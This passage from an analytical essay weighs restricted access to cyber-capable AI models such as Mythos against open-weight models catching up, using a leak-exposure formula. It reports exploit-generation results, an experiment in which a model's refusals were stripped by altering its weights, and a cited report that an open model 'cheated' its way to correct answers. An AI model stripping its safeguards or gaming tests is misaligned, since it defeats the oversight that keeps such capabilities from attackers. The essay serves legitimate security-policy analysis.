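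Outsiders cannot check the partners' 10,000 findings in the same way. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects to being asked to trust Anthropic's figures and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. His first objection is fair, although publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers. His claim about Mythos is harder to accept because Mythos Preview did better than any earlier model in AISI's tests.

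Comparable figures for OpenAI's Daybreak are scarce, so it is hard to tell how many flaws its customers have fixed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* comes closest to isolating the effect of restricted access because it compares firms that had Mythos with firms that did not, but it counts disclosed flaws rather than installed fixes.

### The test on classified systems

The most striking claim about the model's value to a national security customer came from Senator Warner, who said on 11 June that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The Associated Press reported that his source was General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

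About ten days later, the quotation spread on social media as a claim that the model had hacked the NSA. IBTimes UK reports that Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, who had published the quotation, replied on 21 June that it had lost its context, which was an authorised red-team test of the government's own networks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* adds that the testers had used Mythos with other tools.

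*Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts Warner's account of the test with the unnamed official's more modest one, which differ on whether Mythos broke into the systems or only found ways to. The public doesn't know how many systems the agencies tested, what access the testers started with, or how much of the work people and other tools did. The test is good evidence that Mythos can find serious weaknesses in well-guarded networks, but weak evidence of how fast it could attack one without help from people or other tools.

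The agencies benefited only if they then repaired the weaknesses, and no public source confirms that they did. The result also suggests how damaging a leak could be, since a foreign service with the same model might find the same weaknesses.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Restricting a model keeps attackers from a capability only until they can get it elsewhere. In October 2026, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI estimated this delay in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

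The Cyber ECI is a cybersecurity-focused version of Epoch's score that combines results from many tests. Epoch used it to find when the best closed models had scored about the same as the best open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Among closed models, GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and April's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored 162 and 165. The best closed models in October scored 171. Epoch advises caution because some scores rest on only a few tests.

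Epoch appears to count back from October, although GLM-5.3 came out earlier. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Counting from release to release would give a gap of roughly four to six months.

Other estimates are similar. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched February's Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, but on simulated multi-step attacks it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. In April, Lyptus Research had estimated a lag of 5.7 months,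 according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Results vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic had GLM-5.3 attack the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' code. The model produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Less than five months after Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because of the exploits it could produce, anyone could download a model that did nearly as well on this test. Anthropic also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its weights, and the model kept most of its ordinary abilities.

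Open models seem to be further behind on whole attacks. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 realistic scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months. In a separate test of finding planted flaws, code that the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, so its scores on familiar software may overstate its ability.

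A Security built new web applications for its test so that models could not rely on remembered flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both open models, matched or beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. None of the five came from Anthropic, so the test cannot show that open models had caught up with Anthropic's Mythos. But it suggests that their lag on simpler web flaws may already be close to zero.

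For flaws with a published fix, attackers no longer need a restricted model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox patches that had not yet reached users. Without human help, it built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. A victim who opened the attacker's web page would have lost files from their computer. The same approach failed on Chrome. Restricting Mythos can still delay attacks on flaws that nobody has published, but once a fix is public, users' safety depends on how quickly they install it.

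### A simple model of exposure

The lag can be combined with the risk of a leak to estimate how long outsiders might have the restricted capability before they could have got it anyway. The calculation is illustrative, since nobody knows the true leak rate:

expected months of exposure = L − (1 − e^(−hL)) / h

- **L** is the lead in months, from the day the developer shares the model until attackers can get an equal one elsewhere.
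- **h** is the monthly leak rate, which the model treats as constant. A rate of 5% a month is 0.05.
- **e^(−hL)** is the chance of getting through the whole lead without a leak. The number e is about 2.718.
- **(1 − e^(−hL)) / h** is the average number of months within the lead before the first leak. Subtracting it from L leaves the months of exposure.

With Epoch's estimate, L is 6.5 months. At a leak rate of 5% a month, the model stays secure for an average of 5.5 months, which leaves about 1.0 month of exposure. At 20%, it stays secure for an average of 3.6 months, which leaves 2.9 months of exposure.

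These averages combine very different outcomes. With a 5% chance of a leak each month, there is a 72% chance of no leak during the lead. If one happens, outsiders have the capability for about 3.4 months on average.

The rates correspond to programmes of different sizes. If each customer independently has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the combined rate is about 5% a month for 60 customers and about 20% a month for 240.

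Suppose that sharing the model prevents one unit of harm for each month of the lead, or 6.5 units over 6.5 months. The last two columns show how many units of harm each month of exposure would have to cause to cancel that benefit.

| Lead | Exposure at 5% a month | Exposure at 20% a month | Break-even harm at 5% | Break-even harm at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.4 months | 1.2 months | 10.7 | 3.2 |
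| 6.5 months | 1.0 month | 2.9 months | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| 10 months | 2.1 months | 5.7 months | 4.7 | 1.8 |

Suppose the lead is 6.5 months and a small group gets the model and uses it occasionally, doing one unit of harm a month. Sharing is then clearly worthwhile whether the leak rate is 5% or 20%. If the harm is three units a month, sharing is still worthwhile at 5%, where the expected harm is 2.9 units, but not at 20%, where it is 8.6. If several ransomware gangs got the weights and did ten units of harm a month, sharing would do more harm than good even at 5%.

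Shortening the lead from ten months to four cuts exposure at the lower leak rate by more than 80%, because a leak has less time to happen and matters for less time if it does. But defenders also have only four months to fix the flaws they find, which is little time for open-source projects that have so far fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

Uncertainty about the lead increases the expected exposure. If the lead is equally likely to be three months or ten, the average is still 6.5 months, but the expected exposure at 5% rises from 1.0 month to 1.2, because the long lead adds more exposure than the short one removes.

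### What the model leaves out

The formula's most important omission is misuse by approved users. If an agency uses the model for spying that its contract forbids, nothing has leaked, so the formula counts no exposure. If there is a 10% chance that one customer misuses the model from the first day, that adds an average of 0.65 months of misuse over a 6.5-month lead, about two-thirds as much as the leaks add at 5%. The misuse may continue after rivals catch up, because the customer will probably receive the next model too. An intelligence agency also has trained staff and targets it has already chosen, so a month of its misuse could do more damage than a month of access by hobbyists.

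The formula also assumes that every leak lasts until the lead ends. This suits stolen weights but overstates the harm of a stolen login, which the developer can revoke. For example, it would count the first-day access to Mythos Preview in April as exposure for the whole lead. The formula understates the harm of a leaked exploit, which keeps working on unpatched machines after the lead ends.

Sharing a model with a new customer prevents little harm until the customer has installed its first fixes, and in the meantime the flaws it has found but not fixed accumulate. In November, more than 4,400 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported had no known fix, and a thief who stole the list of them would not need the model to find them.

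Each new restricted model also creates a new lead. A single intruder who stays hidden in a customer's network, or a single dishonest employee who keeps their job, can expose several generations of models.

### The case for vetted defenders first

Anthropic argues for giving the model to the defenders of important software first, so that they gain an "asymmetric advantage". Mozilla's 271 fixes are the best evidence for this, because one organisation's work protected everyone who updated Firefox.

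The figures support sharing most clearly when the programme is small. If each organisation carries a 1% yearly risk of a leak, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners would produce about 0.8 months of expected exposure over the lead Epoch estimates, and 200 customers would produce about 2.5 months. The larger programme would need to prevent roughly three times as much harm to achieve the same benefit per month of exposure, which is doubtful if the first partners were the ones whose software mattered most.

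Anthropic has since found ways to help more defenders without giving them direct access. In August, it set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, including by patching it. On these figures, the fund and the Mythos scans in Claude Security are both better than giving more customers direct access, because they add fewer people who could leak the model and put more effort into repairs.

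### The case for wide release

Others think restriction achieves too little. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open models have closed the gap and made the argument over Mythos pointless. More than 100 security experts, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, made a related point in a letter opposing the June directive. They wrote that it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" while America's adversaries were advancing rapidly, the Associated Press reports. They asked the government to lift its order, which is a smaller request than asking for Mythos to be released without safeguards.

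Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, presents openness as a form of defence. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI opposes open release of dangerous capabilities. Both views appear in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which also reports that GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the offensive cyber tasks SaferAI gave it.

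GLM-5.3 is the strongest evidence for wide release, but it came out two months after Uren wrote. In June, the best open model was GLM-5.2, and AISI warned that its own results could not show whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made. By the autumn, keeping Mythos Preview from the public achieved much less, but the newest closed models were still well ahead of open ones, at 171 against 160 on Epoch's scale.

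Releasing a model without safeguards would give attackers the capability for the whole lead. With a 6.5-month lead, restricting access avoids an average of 5.5 months of exposure at the lower leak rate and 3.6 months at the higher one. Wide release would be better only if the extra defenders prevented more harm than attackers caused in those months. That could happen with flaws that open models already find easily. It is less likely with new exploits, because attackers can use them immediately while defenders wait for a fix.

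### The case for keeping the strongest models from everyone

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. They mainly worry about losing control of such systems, but a halt would also stop developers from sharing stronger models with spy agencies. The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on its first day is probably the best evidence that even a small release is hard to contain.

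If one developer withheld its model while other developers carried on, no customer could leak it, but defenders would get no head start. About six months later, attackers could download a similar model and find many of the flaws still unfixed. The developer could reduce this disadvantage by looking for flaws itself and sharing only the reports.

A halt that bound every developer, including Z.ai, would make the lead much longer. With a lead of five years and a leak rate of 5% a month, outsiders would have a shared model for about 41 of the 60 months on average. Under a global halt, the formula therefore gives a strong reason not to share a dangerous model that already exists. But countries would have to agree on such a halt and verify it, and a developer deciding today cannot assume that they will.

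### The case for refusing offensive users

OpenAI's narrower government terms allow defensive work but bar offensive operations. The Trenchant thefts are the best evidence that people who build exploits for governments can lose control of them.

Refusing one offensive cyber agency would do little to reduce the overall leak rate. In a programme of 60 customers where the agency is ten times as likely to leak as any other, removing it would cut the expected exposure over a 6.5-month lead from about 1.08 months to 0.94, a reduction of roughly four days.

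The stronger reasons against sharing are that the agency may use the model in ways the supplier opposes and may keep flaws secret that a defender would report. If it disclosed only half of the flaws it found in widely used software, the public would lose much of the benefit of giving it the model. A ban on offensive use is meant to prevent this while still letting the NSA test its own networks. Refusing the agency entirely would have left weaknesses in those classified systems that someone else could find.
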